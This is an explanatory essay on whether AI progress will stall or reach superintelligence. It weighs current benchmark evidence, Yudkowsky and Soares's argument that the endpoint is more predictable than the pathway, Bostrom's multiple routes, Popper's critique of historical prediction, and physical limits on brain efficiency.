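# Whether AI will stay limited, and why the endpoint is easier to predict than the pathway

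## What the question asks and where AI stands

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or writing a program. Most of its recent progress has come from large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train these models to predict text, then train them by trial and error to carry out tasks. A model that has tools such as a web browser and works through many steps unattended is called an agent.

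People disagree about how far AI will improve. Much of the disagreement is about human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that does nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers think AI development will end in superintelligence, whatever path it takes. Others expect progress to stop near or below human ability, or expect people to stop it.

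### Three questions in one

"Will AI stay limited?" combines three questions: whether AI can exceed human ability at all, whether anybody will build such AI, and when and how that will happen. These need separate answers because people never build many of the things they could, and someone can be sure that a thing will come without knowing when.

Stockfish is a chess program far stronger than any human player. If a club player plays against it, Stockfish will win, but the club player cannot predict on which move or by what manoeuvre. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, points out that a person would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves. The example shows only that it is coherent to be confident about an outcome without being able to predict the path to it. Confidence about superintelligence needs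 separate grounds, because superintelligence does not exist and has no record of wins like Stockfish's.

A numerical example shows the same separation. An imaginary forecaster might think there is a 95% chance that superintelligence is possible, an 80% chance that somebody builds it if it is possible, and a 25% chance that it arrives by 2030 if somebody ever builds it. The forecaster's probability is then 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% for eventual arrival and 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 19% for arrival by 2030. "It is probably coming" and "it is probably not coming by 2030" both describe this forecast accurately, so two people who each quote one of them could argue without disagreeing.

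Forecasters revise their dates often and by a lot. In early March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that predictions made in mid-January about what AI would do in software by the end of the year were already much too conservative. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to 2027. Shortly before, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it doesn't address whether one will happen.

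### Ceilings, stalls and paradigms

People who think AI will stay limited can mean that it faces a ceiling or a stall. A ceiling is a level of ability that AI cannot pass, whatever the effort. A stall is a long halt or steep slowdown in progress, whether or not a ceiling exists. Airliner speed, for example, has stalled without a known ceiling. No airliner has carried paying passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003, though no law of physics prevents it.

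A paradigm is a basic approach to building AI, within which researchers make many smaller improvements. The current paradigm is large language models. If they reach their limits, progress stalls until somebody finds another approach. AI would stay limited permanently only if no approach could do better. So evidence that language models are nearing their limits is strong evidence about when more capable AI could be built, but rather weak evidence about whether it is possible.

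Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Suppose a company trains a new model with ten times the computation of its last one, using a new method that gets the same result from a third of the computation. Effective compute has then grown thirtyfold. A shortage of chips or electricity directly limits the factor of ten but not the factor of three, at least until researchers need more chips to test their ideas. Anyone who predicts that scarce hardware will stall AI therefore has to consider algorithmic progress too.

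### Why human level is a band

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives two reasons why "human level" is not a fixed standard. People differ greatly in schooling, culture and available tools, so "a human" is not a single reference point. Any given person is also good at the kinds of task their surroundings required, not at problems in general.

Human performance varies widely even within one profession. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed people fixing small problems in its own software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. An AI that worked at the contractors' speed would have been at human level compared with them, but far below it compared with the staff.

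AI systems are uneven too, but their strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, advises readers in *The Problem* to drop the idea of "human-level" AI and expect weaker systems to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) found similar unevenness when it compared AI with a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from human psychology in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, scored 57%, while its predecessor GPT-4 scored 27%. Models of that time did well on knowledge but very badly at storing new long-term memories, so the total score gives little idea of any single ability.

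*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found similar strengths and weaknesses in each system it tested. Language, social understanding and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities. Planning and object permanence were among the weakest. Object permanence is the understanding, which toddlers already have, that an object still exists when it is out of sight.

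Human level is a range, because people differ in ability and AI is better at some tasks than others. AI enters the range when it matches ordinary people at the tasks it does best, and leaves it when it matches the best people at the tasks it does worst. These two events could be many years apart. AI is now well inside the range. In 2026 it settled mathematical problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades, but it is still worse than competent professionals at judging which research is worth doing.

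Definitions of AGI set different thresholds, so forecasts depend on which definition they use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several, including one that requires AI to perform most human professions at the level of "a typical human" and another that requires it to do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. AI could meet the first definition years before it matched skilled people at nearly everything. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme uses a scale instead of a single threshold. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it, the scheme grades performance in levels from emerging to superhuman and records breadth separately. The chess engine Stockfish would then count as superhuman but narrow, and a chatbot that is passable at everything would count as general but low on the scale.

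### How researchers compare AI with people

Comparing such uneven abilities requires a common unit, and the best-known one is working time. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues timed professionals on tasks that took from seconds to many hours, nearly all of them in software, and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

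A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on tasks they get right, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

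In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is too low for work people depend on, and that a chart of software tasks doesn't measure general intelligence. Both points are fair, and METR accepts much of the second. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of paid work. It also compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, which is less than an employee who knows the project could do.

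Software dominates these tests partly because it has many checkable tasks, whose results can be verified quickly and automatically. Checkable tasks include writing a formal proof, which a proof-checking program accepts or rejects, and writing a program that comes with tests. They also suit reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. The model makes many attempts, a checker marks each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever produced good marks. This works well when marking is easy and accurate, but much less well when success is vague or takes a long time to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of this harder kind of task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on three measures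 concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress on harder-to-verify work may not have sped up in the same way.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The best public models can finish checkable tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, according to the November update of METR's time-horizon measure (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). But in figures OpenAI released in November, its agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models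 (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). The most obvious weakness is judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own use, and its staff found none of the designs good enough. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Faisal, 2026).

The two OpenAI announcements are compatible. The September one describes tasks that a system can do with a person directing it, and the November one reports how often agents succeed alone on employees' actual work. Much of the current disagreement about AI's abilities depends on which of these a writer has in mind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate AI's abilities, because people who build machine-graded tests tend to leave out the mess of real work.

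AI can be weak at hard-to-check work and still be improving at it quickly. METR rated the best test designs by Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, as "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, it had rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar". Todd's main reply to sceptics in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026) is that AI is worse at hard-to-check work, but only a couple of years behind, and is improving there too. One step up on one rating scale is weak evidence for this claim. METR also has few judgement tasks, and its researchers say such work is hard to quantify.

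### The main answers

MIRI holds that human ability is not a limit for AI and that superintelligence will follow unless governments halt development. It does not rule out superintelligence arriving in the next year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it took two decades. Others expect progress to stall, either because current methods cannot provide something essential, such as reliability or judgement, or because chips, electricity, data or money will run short. Progress could also stop by choice, if governments forbid the next step, companies decline to take it, or customers do not want it enough to pay for it.

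Some people hold more than one of these views. MIRI sees no technical barrier that would keep AI limited, so it campaigns for a halt. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better) may be less than a year away. He also accepts that bottlenecks could get in the way, that the estimates could be wrong, and that "we could stop the labs".

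## The argument that the endpoint is easier to predict than the pathway

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, hold that superintelligence is coming unless people stop it, and that nobody can know when. They wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its companion site, If Anyone Builds It, gives their answers to readers' questions. They are best known for their view that superintelligence would kill everyone, but their case that it will arrive doesn't depend on that view.

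### The premises

Their case for arrival comes down to four premises and two conclusions:

1. Superintelligence is physically possible.
2. Many people strongly want more capable AI, and they have the money and skill to work on it.
3. Their effort continues.
4. There are several ways to reach superintelligence, so one method can fail without ending the attempt.
5. Therefore somebody eventually builds it.
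6. Nothing in the premises fixes how long this takes, so nobody can name the date.

Human brains are made of ordinary matter, so general intelligence is physically possible. Birds similarly showed early aircraft designers that something heavier than air could fly, although the aeroplanes that eventually worked did not flap their wings. But the brain proves only that human-level intelligence is possible. The argument that superintelligence is possible also requires that human ability is not close to the maximum.

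There is plenty of evidence that people want more capable AI. MIRI points out that the leading companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can. This is a lower goal than greatly exceeding people, but a company that reached it would have an obvious reason to keep going, since a better model would still take customers from a worse one.

The argument depends on efforts to advance AI continuing. The international halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would make this premise false, so someone who expects governments to impose and maintain one can accept every other premise on the list and still think AI will stay limited.

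Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. People could want something possible, pursue it for centuries in several ways, and still fail because it is too difficult. The argument is incomplete without a reason to think that sustained effort towards something possible will succeed. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work made superintelligence widely discussed, offers two such reasons, which come after Yudkowsky and Soares's examples.

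### Easy calls and hard calls

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into "easy calls and hard calls". They count the date of dangerous AI as a hard call and say they can't predict it. An easy call is easier because it depends on fewer unknown facts, though it can still be wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. In 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years, although the government would have found that extremely useful. They conclude that even the first person to see that a technology is possible can't tell when it will arrive.

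The letter, which Albert Einstein signed, was also wrong about part of the pathway. It suggested that a nuclear bomb might be too heavy for an aeroplane and might have to be carried into a port by boat, but six years later aeroplanes dropped two nuclear bombs.

Szilard's case gives the argument only limited support, because he had unusually good grounds for his prediction. By 1939, physicists had split uranium nuclei and found that each split releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Szilard therefore knew what process would release the energy, but not how much uranium a bomb would need or whether a government would pay to purify it. Even so, the letter described very powerful bombs as "conceivable" and much less certain than the chain reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident about superintelligence than Szilard was about the bomb, although nobody has a theory of intelligence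 as good as the 1939 theory of fission.

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish as an example of a foreseeable result with unforeseeable steps. If a club player writes down the likely moves of a game against it, the game on paper is between two club players and could end either way. The player should still bet on Stockfish, because they know how strong it is, and their best guesses about individual moves leave that information out. Knowing its strength also changes how to interpret a strange move. A beginner who makes one has probably made a mistake, but if Stockfish makes one, the opponent has probably missed something.

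Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish as an analogy for a superintelligence that already exists and has a goal. They argue that such a system would achieve its goal by means that people could not predict. The analogy gives no evidence about whether anyone will build the system. To use it to argue that someone will, one would have to find something in AI development that pushes towards superintelligence as reliably as Stockfish pushes towards checkmate.

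Other writers have pointed out that distant events can be easier to predict than near ones. Bostrom (2009) observes in *The Future of Humanity* that a traveller's position one hour into a journey may be very uncertain, even though she will predictably be at her destination after five hours. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky finds it easier to predict that the planet will get warmer than whether it will rain next weekend.

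Karnofsky also explains why this might apply to AI. Predicting the first commercial uses of a new system requires knowing what it can do, what the alternatives cost, and how hard it would be for people to switch. But he thinks very general economic reasoning is enough to show that progress would be explosive if people could cheaply copy something with human-like research ability. This prediction assumes such AI exists, so it leaves open whether anyone will build it.

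### Several routes to the same place

Bostrom's first reason for expecting arrival is that there is more than one way to get there. In 2014 he described five in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*:

- Programmers could borrow the basic principles of the brain without copying its biological details.
- Mathematicians could work out from first principles how an intelligent system should operate.
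- Developers could rely on huge amounts of computation, for example by running an artificial version of evolution.
- Engineers could slice and scan a preserved human brain and run a copy of it on a computer.
- Genetic engineering and better institutions could make people more intelligent, and they would then make faster progress in computer science.

Bostrom expected several of these to succeed "eventually" if science and technology kept advancing, but did not know which would be first. Researchers in one survey had put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 50%. Bostrom had no strong opinion about the date, and said it could be much sooner or very much later than that.

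Twelve years later, the leading approach is large language models, which borrow loosely from the brain and need enormous amounts of computation. Bostrom came fairly close when he wrote that massive hardware could partly substitute for mathematical insight, but none of the five routes in his 2014 article describes language models. That mismatch is decent evidence that the pathway is hard to predict, though it isn't evidence about the endpoint, which nobody has reached.

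### What several routes do to the odds

A forecaster can be fairly sure that superintelligence will be built and still have little idea how. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five independent routes to superintelligence each have a 30% chance of succeeding within 30 years. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%. Because the routes are equally promising, the chance that any particular one succeeds first is a fifth of that, or about 17%.

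The date is also very uncertain. If each route's chance of success stays the same in every year it is tried, there is a 50% chance that the first success comes within 12 years, an 11% chance that it comes within two, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 39. Even a forecaster who knew every probability in this example exactly could not name a useful date.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent. Suppose there is a 40% chance of an obstacle that blocks all of them, such as a lasting worldwide ban, or some unknown fact that makes anything much above human intelligence hopelessly difficult to build. The routes then matter only in the other 60% of cases, and the chance of success is 0.6 × 83%, or 50%. Adding more routes helps very little:

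| Number of routes | Chance of success with no common obstacle | Chance of success with a 40% chance of a common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 58% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 60% |

If there is a 40% chance that something blocks every route to superintelligence, the chance of reaching it can't exceed 60%, however many routes there are. People who disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive should therefore spend less time counting routes and more time discussing what could block all of them.

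The table treats 30% as each route's chance of success when there is no common obstacle. If 30% is instead the overall chance, with the risk of the obstacle already included, then each route must have a 50% chance when the obstacle is absent. Without the obstacle, at least one of the five routes would then succeed 97% of the time, and the overall chance of at least one success would be 58% rather than 50%. A forecaster who lowers the estimate for each route because of a possible ban, and then lowers the total for the same ban, has counted it twice.

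Bostrom's five routes are connected, so they give less protection against failure than five independent routes would. Four of them need a lot of computing power, and all of them need funding and a working civilisation, so a single shortage or disaster could stop several at once. Failure on one route can also be a warning about the rest. However, progress on one route can help another. Bostrom expected that attempts to copy a whole brain would produce ideas for brain-inspired software before they succeeded, and that more intelligent people would speed up computer science in general.

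### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's second reason is a general claim about technology, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological effort does "not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. The argument from Yudkowsky and Soares lacks a principle of this kind. If the conjecture is true, and superintelligence is possible and counts as an important basic capability, then superintelligence will arrive as long as that effort continues.

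The conjecture is about capabilities because people can often get the same capability from different technologies. Crossing an ocean in a day is a capability, and a particular design of jet engine is only one way to get it. Bostrom accepts that funding decisions affect which capabilities come sooner, but he thinks they don't affect which ones people eventually get. People may still reach a neglected capability through some other technology, or general improvements in instruments and understanding may make the neglected technology so easy to develop that even a tiny effort succeeds.

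Bostrom also explains how the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult for people ever to develop, which would put a ceiling on AI. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do it, even though the rest of science carried on. For AI, that would mean a permanent choice to keep it limited. The conjecture rules out both possibilities, but it is not evidence against either. Bostrom offers it as a bold version of an idea he finds plausible, and says that someone could accept the general idea and look for exceptions.

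The condition about effort concerns science and technology as a whole, so it would still hold under a treaty that stopped only AI research. If the conjecture is right, chips, mathematics and brain science would keep improving under such a treaty, and building superintelligence would become easier every decade, until a small group could do it in secret. The treaty would then have to become stricter over time to keep working. People who think a permanent halt is feasible have to believe either that enforcement could keep up or that the conjecture has exceptions.

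Effort could also stop altogether. Bostrom's paper discusses human extinction, repeated collapses of civilisation and a permanent plateau as possible futures. In his 2014 article he went further, and wrote that the only thing that might prevent superintelligence is another technology or some other catastrophe destroying humanity first.

The conjecture also has no time limit. It would be true whether superintelligence arrived in 2030 or in the year 5000. It therefore supports the claim that superintelligence will come eventually, but not that anyone now alive will see it. A forecast for this century needs evidence about how hard the remaining problems are.

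### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because it depends on what people will discover. He was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws that make it predictable. Marxism was his main modern example.

Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. The reason for the second premise, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is that if people could predict what they will know in future, they would already know it. Popper later worked out a more formal version. Its central claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is that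 no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

A researcher in 2010 who predicted in full detail how ChatGPT would work, including the network's design and how to train it, would have invented it in 2010. Likewise, anyone who could now completely describe whatever discoveries separate today's AI from superintelligence would already have made them. So the pathway is hard to predict for a logical reason as well as practical ones.

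Popper's argument is also a problem for people who are confident about the endpoint. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, where Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under certain conditions. He claimed to have ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge may affect it, but the arrival of superintelligence depends on new knowledge about as much as anything could.

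One reply is that people can predict a discovery in outline without being able to make it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television because they knew what it would do, though they didn't understand how to build a set. The article's preferred reply is that Popper's middle step is true only because of how he defines future knowledge. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. It doesn't follow that every important development depends on such knowledge, or that people can know nothing about the future.

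Both replies show that Popper did not prove forecasts like this one impossible, but they give no reason to believe any particular forecast. The people who predicted television look prescient partly because television arrived, and other people were just as sure about inventions that never came.

Popper's distinction between trends and laws is a bigger problem for this argument. He accepted that trends exist and are useful to notice, but held that an unexplained trend can't support an unconditional prediction, because it may stop when the conditions behind it change. On this view, someone who sees a chart of rising AI ability and expects the rise to continue to superintelligence has to say what is causing it and why that cause will persist.

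### What pushes AI towards the endpoint

When people predict an endpoint reliably, they usually know why many different pathways lead to it. Nobody could calculate the movements of a single water molecule in a mug of hot tea, but an ice cube dropped into the mug will still melt, because heat flows from the tea to the ice whatever each molecule does. Stockfish wins because it searches for its opponent's best replies and avoids moves that lose to them, so it plays well whichever opening the opponent chooses. Bostrom's traveller arrives because she wants to, and takes another road when the first one is closed. Karnofsky can be more confident about warming than about rain because greenhouse gases trap heat whether the week is wet or dry.

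For AI, competition between developers is the best candidate for a process that could lead to the same endpoint by different paths. Many groups try different changes to their systems and keep the ones that make the systems more capable. The money that better systems earn pays for the next attempt. If a method stops working, researchers and investors have reasons to look for another, and the process doesn't depend on any single company or country succeeding.

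The history of AI gives this mechanism some support. Funding collapsed in two "AI winters", first in the mid-1970s, when researchers realised that many projects could never do what they had promised, and again at the end of the 1980s. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes how technical work continued through the second winter, and how the field recovered in the 1990s with newly popular methods that included neural networks. So the effort to develop AI has survived two serious failures and a change of paradigm, although it can weaken for years at a time.

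Competition is still a much weaker mechanism than heat flow. Ice has always melted in hot tea, whereas the search for superintelligence has happened only once and is unfinished. Developers also compete to make money, which leads to more capable AI only as long as customers will pay for it and governments allow it. And people, unlike molecules, can respond to a forecast. Government officials who read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could decide to stop superintelligence from being built.

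Another weakness is that competition works best when improvements come in small steps that each pay for the next. If the next paradigm needs 20 years of research that produces nothing anyone would buy, companies might give up, and progress would then depend on universities and patient governments. Superintelligence could still arrive, but competition would no longer be a reason to expect it.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that people who worry about superintelligence have skipped explaining how it would come about. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he complains that some of them treat its inevitability as "an article of faith". He imagines a scientist who is convinced that people will soon bring dinosaurs back to life. Colleagues would demand a realistic and specific explanation, and would laugh if the scientist could only answer that genetics is moving fast.

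Dinosaurs are a useful test of the argument because they seem to satisfy most of its premises. They are physically possible, since they existed. Many people would pay to see one, and genetics research shows no sign of stopping. Most people still don't expect living dinosaurs, because there is no good route to them. DNA breaks down over time, and the oldest that scientists have recovered is about two million years old, while the large dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. Knowing that something is possible, that people want it and that research will continue is therefore not enough to predict that it will be made.

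The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about routes, which is better supported for AI than for dinosaurs. Developers have a method that has produced increasingly capable systems for years, and they can measure the improvement. Nobody has made a series of animals that are each more like a dinosaur than the last. But the method may stop working before it produces superintelligence, so Newport can fairly ask for evidence that it won't, or that another will replace it. His example also concerns what will happen "soon". Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that nobody has shown superintelligence will come soon, and still hold that it will come.

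### Can a forecast without a date be wrong?

One objection to that defence is that no observation could disprove the prediction that superintelligence will exist one day, because every year without it is consistent with its arriving later. Popper thought that a scientific theory must be refutable, and this prediction is not. Believers could keep postponing the date forever, and the field's record makes this worry more serious. Bostrom notes that people in the 1940s often expected machines with human-level general intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date then moved back by about one year every year.

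Yudkowsky and Soares reply on If Anyone Builds It that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away. This is correct, and it is a good answer to anyone who sees no hurry because there is no date. In the five-route example, the forecaster could not name the year, but there was an 11% chance of success within two years. Not knowing the date doesn't show that it is close either. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that nobody knows whether smarter-than-human AI is imminent or far off. But their reply addresses only urgency, and doesn't explain how anyone could find out that the forecast was wrong.

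Bostrom similarly argues that AI isn't impossible, or certain never to come, just because some people expected it too early. He thinks the delay was mainly because the technical problems were harder than the pioneers thought, which leaves open how much harder. This is a fair defence of the endpoint, but people should become a little less confident each time they use it, because repeated delays are what one would expect if the problem were insoluble.

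Probabilities show how much less confident the forecaster should become. Suppose that the common obstacle in the five-route example, which had a 40% chance of existing, would be permanent. If 30 years of full effort pass without success, the forecaster should raise the probability of the obstacle from 40% to 80%. This is because there was a 40% chance that the obstacle existed and made failure certain, but only a 10% chance that it was absent and all five routes failed anyway (0.6 × 17%). The obstacle is therefore four times as likely as its absence, given the failure. After 60 years without success, its probability would be 96%. A forecaster who started with these numbers would eventually have to abandon the forecast, although no single year would refute it.

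A more cautious forecaster could avoid this by giving each route only a 3% chance of succeeding in 30 years. Thirty years of failure would then raise the probability of the obstacle from 40% to just 44%. Someone who says "eventually" and gives no probabilities can always claim to have meant something slower. The objection therefore succeeds against a forecast without probabilities, and answering it requires at least rough odds for some dates. MIRI has partly done this by saying that it would be only moderately surprised if superintelligence took two decades, which implies that a much longer wait would surprise it more.

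Critics can check the forecast's premises now, without waiting decades. Popper's critic Imre Lakatos argued that scientists rarely give up a large theory after one failed test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, such theories fall, if at all, when the research programme around them gradually stalls. The forecast of superintelligence could fail in the same way. Researchers might find a reason why ability can't rise much above the human level, or several approaches might stop producing progress, one after another, with nothing to replace them. Governments might also agree to halt AI development and maintain the halt while the rest of science advanced.

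## Whether there is room above human ability

If people were already close to the best that any thinking system can do, AI might match them and then have almost no room to improve.

The statistician I. J. Good thought there was plenty of room above human ability. In 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) accepted that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could, at double the cost, build a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person.

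Good gave no evidence that double would be enough, but his argument would work at many other prices, provided that people who can build a human-level machine can also improve it. The philosopher David Chalmers examines that condition in *The Singularity* (2010) and points out that some methods of making intelligence can't easily be extended. Having children is one, since parents can't get much cleverer children by doing it better. Copying a brain in software might be another, because a more accurate copy would only be more like the original. But if human-level AI comes from machine learning, developers can improve the learning procedure and run it for longer. Large language models are made this way, so they are the kind of AI Chalmers expected people to be able to extend.

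### What machines could have that brains lack

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages that a digital mind could have over a biological one. The research group AI Impacts reprints the list as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Some of them are easy to compare directly:

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of each element | About 200 signals a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
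| Speed of signals | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second |
| Size | Just under 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | A warehouse or larger |
| Items held in mind at once | Four or five | As many as the design and memory allow |
| Making another expert | Decades of growth and teaching | Copying a file to another machine |

Copying may matter as much as speed. A hospital with one excellent surgeon must wait many years to train a second, who starts with none of the first one's memories. If an AI learned to do a job well, its owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed. Bostrom adds that copies could pool what they learn, so that each of a billion copies would know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. Sharing knowledge would be easiest between copies of the same program, because two differently built systems might store the same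 knowledge in incompatible ways.

Software is also easier to experiment on. Researchers could add simulated neurons to one region of a digital brain, test the result and undo the change the same afternoon. They could also build dedicated circuits for subjects that people find hard. Recognising a face takes an enormous amount of computation but feels effortless because the brain has dedicated circuits for it, while geometry feels difficult because people have to do it with general-purpose thinking. Bostrom suggests that a machine with dedicated circuits for engineering or programming might do that work as easily as people see.

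The brain also evolved under limits that engineers don't face. MIRI points out that a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a much wider pelvis would make walking upright harder. Energy was another limit. The brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, which would have been hard to sustain for ancestors who often went hungry. Signal speed was probably a less important limit. By Bostrom's figures, a brain could be about 60 centimetres across and still send a signal from one side to the other and back within a hundredth of a second.

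But a bigger brain isn't necessarily a more intelligent one. Sperm whales have brains about five times the size of a human's, yet there is no evidence that they can do physics. Extra hardware helps only if the design makes good use of it, so greater size, speed and memory give AI designers an opportunity to build more intelligent systems but don't guarantee that they will.

The timing of human civilisation is another reason to doubt that people are at the upper limit of intelligence. Human technology developed very quickly by evolutionary standards once people were intelligent enough to accumulate knowledge. If civilisation starts as soon as any species crosses some threshold of intelligence, the first species to build one should be only just above that threshold. A reader made this argument in a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, a long post by Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer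 hardware. Cannell agreed that humans may simply have been first, but replied that this is little evidence of how far biology could go. That seems right, since the argument doesn't show how high the upper limit is.

### The energy cost of thinking

Any computation that erases information must release some energy as heat. The minimum for each bit erased, called the Landauer limit after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature measured from absolute zero. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which at this limit would be enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits every second.

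How that compares with the brain's actual work depends on what counts as a step of computation. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetical operations a second for the brain. If each operation erased 16 bits, which is about the most that multiplying two eight-bit numbers needs to erase, the physical minimum power for the whole brain would be 0.05 to 0.5 milliwatts. The brain would then be using roughly 40,000 to 400,000 times that minimum.

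Some estimates are much higher. Kaj Sotala, who has written about the advantages of digital minds, quotes a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second for running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. At the top of that range, erasing even one bit per operation would take 30,000 watts at the Landauer limit, and a brain runs on 20. The high figures must therefore include work a computer does to imitate neurons, beyond what the neurons do themselves.

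### Cannell's argument that the brain is near its limits

Cannell thinks that comparing the brain with the Landauer limit makes it look much more wasteful than it is. In *Brain Efficiency* he calculates the least energy that a brain-like machine could use if it worked in the way that brains and ordinary computers do:

- A bit held with only the Landauer energy flips by mistake almost half the time. Cannell puts the energy for a reliable bit at around 50 times as much.
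- At each synapse, the junction between two neurons, the brain does something like multiplying an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. Doing this with eight-bit precision in an analogue device takes about 100,000 charged particles. All the brain's synapses together would need between 0.1 and 1 watt.
- Most of the brain is wiring, and signals in ordinary wires lose energy along their whole length. Reliable signalling would take about another watt.

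He puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts and concludes that it is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons, may also be about as small as physics allows.

DaemonicSigil's reply to Cannell, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that a computer can use plenty of energy to hold a bit reliably, then recover most of that energy when erasing the bit. A computer can also multiply digitally instead of using 100,000 particles. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. On these assumptions, an eight-bit multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts of energy, while Cannell's method needs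 about 6,000, nearly 20,000 times as much.

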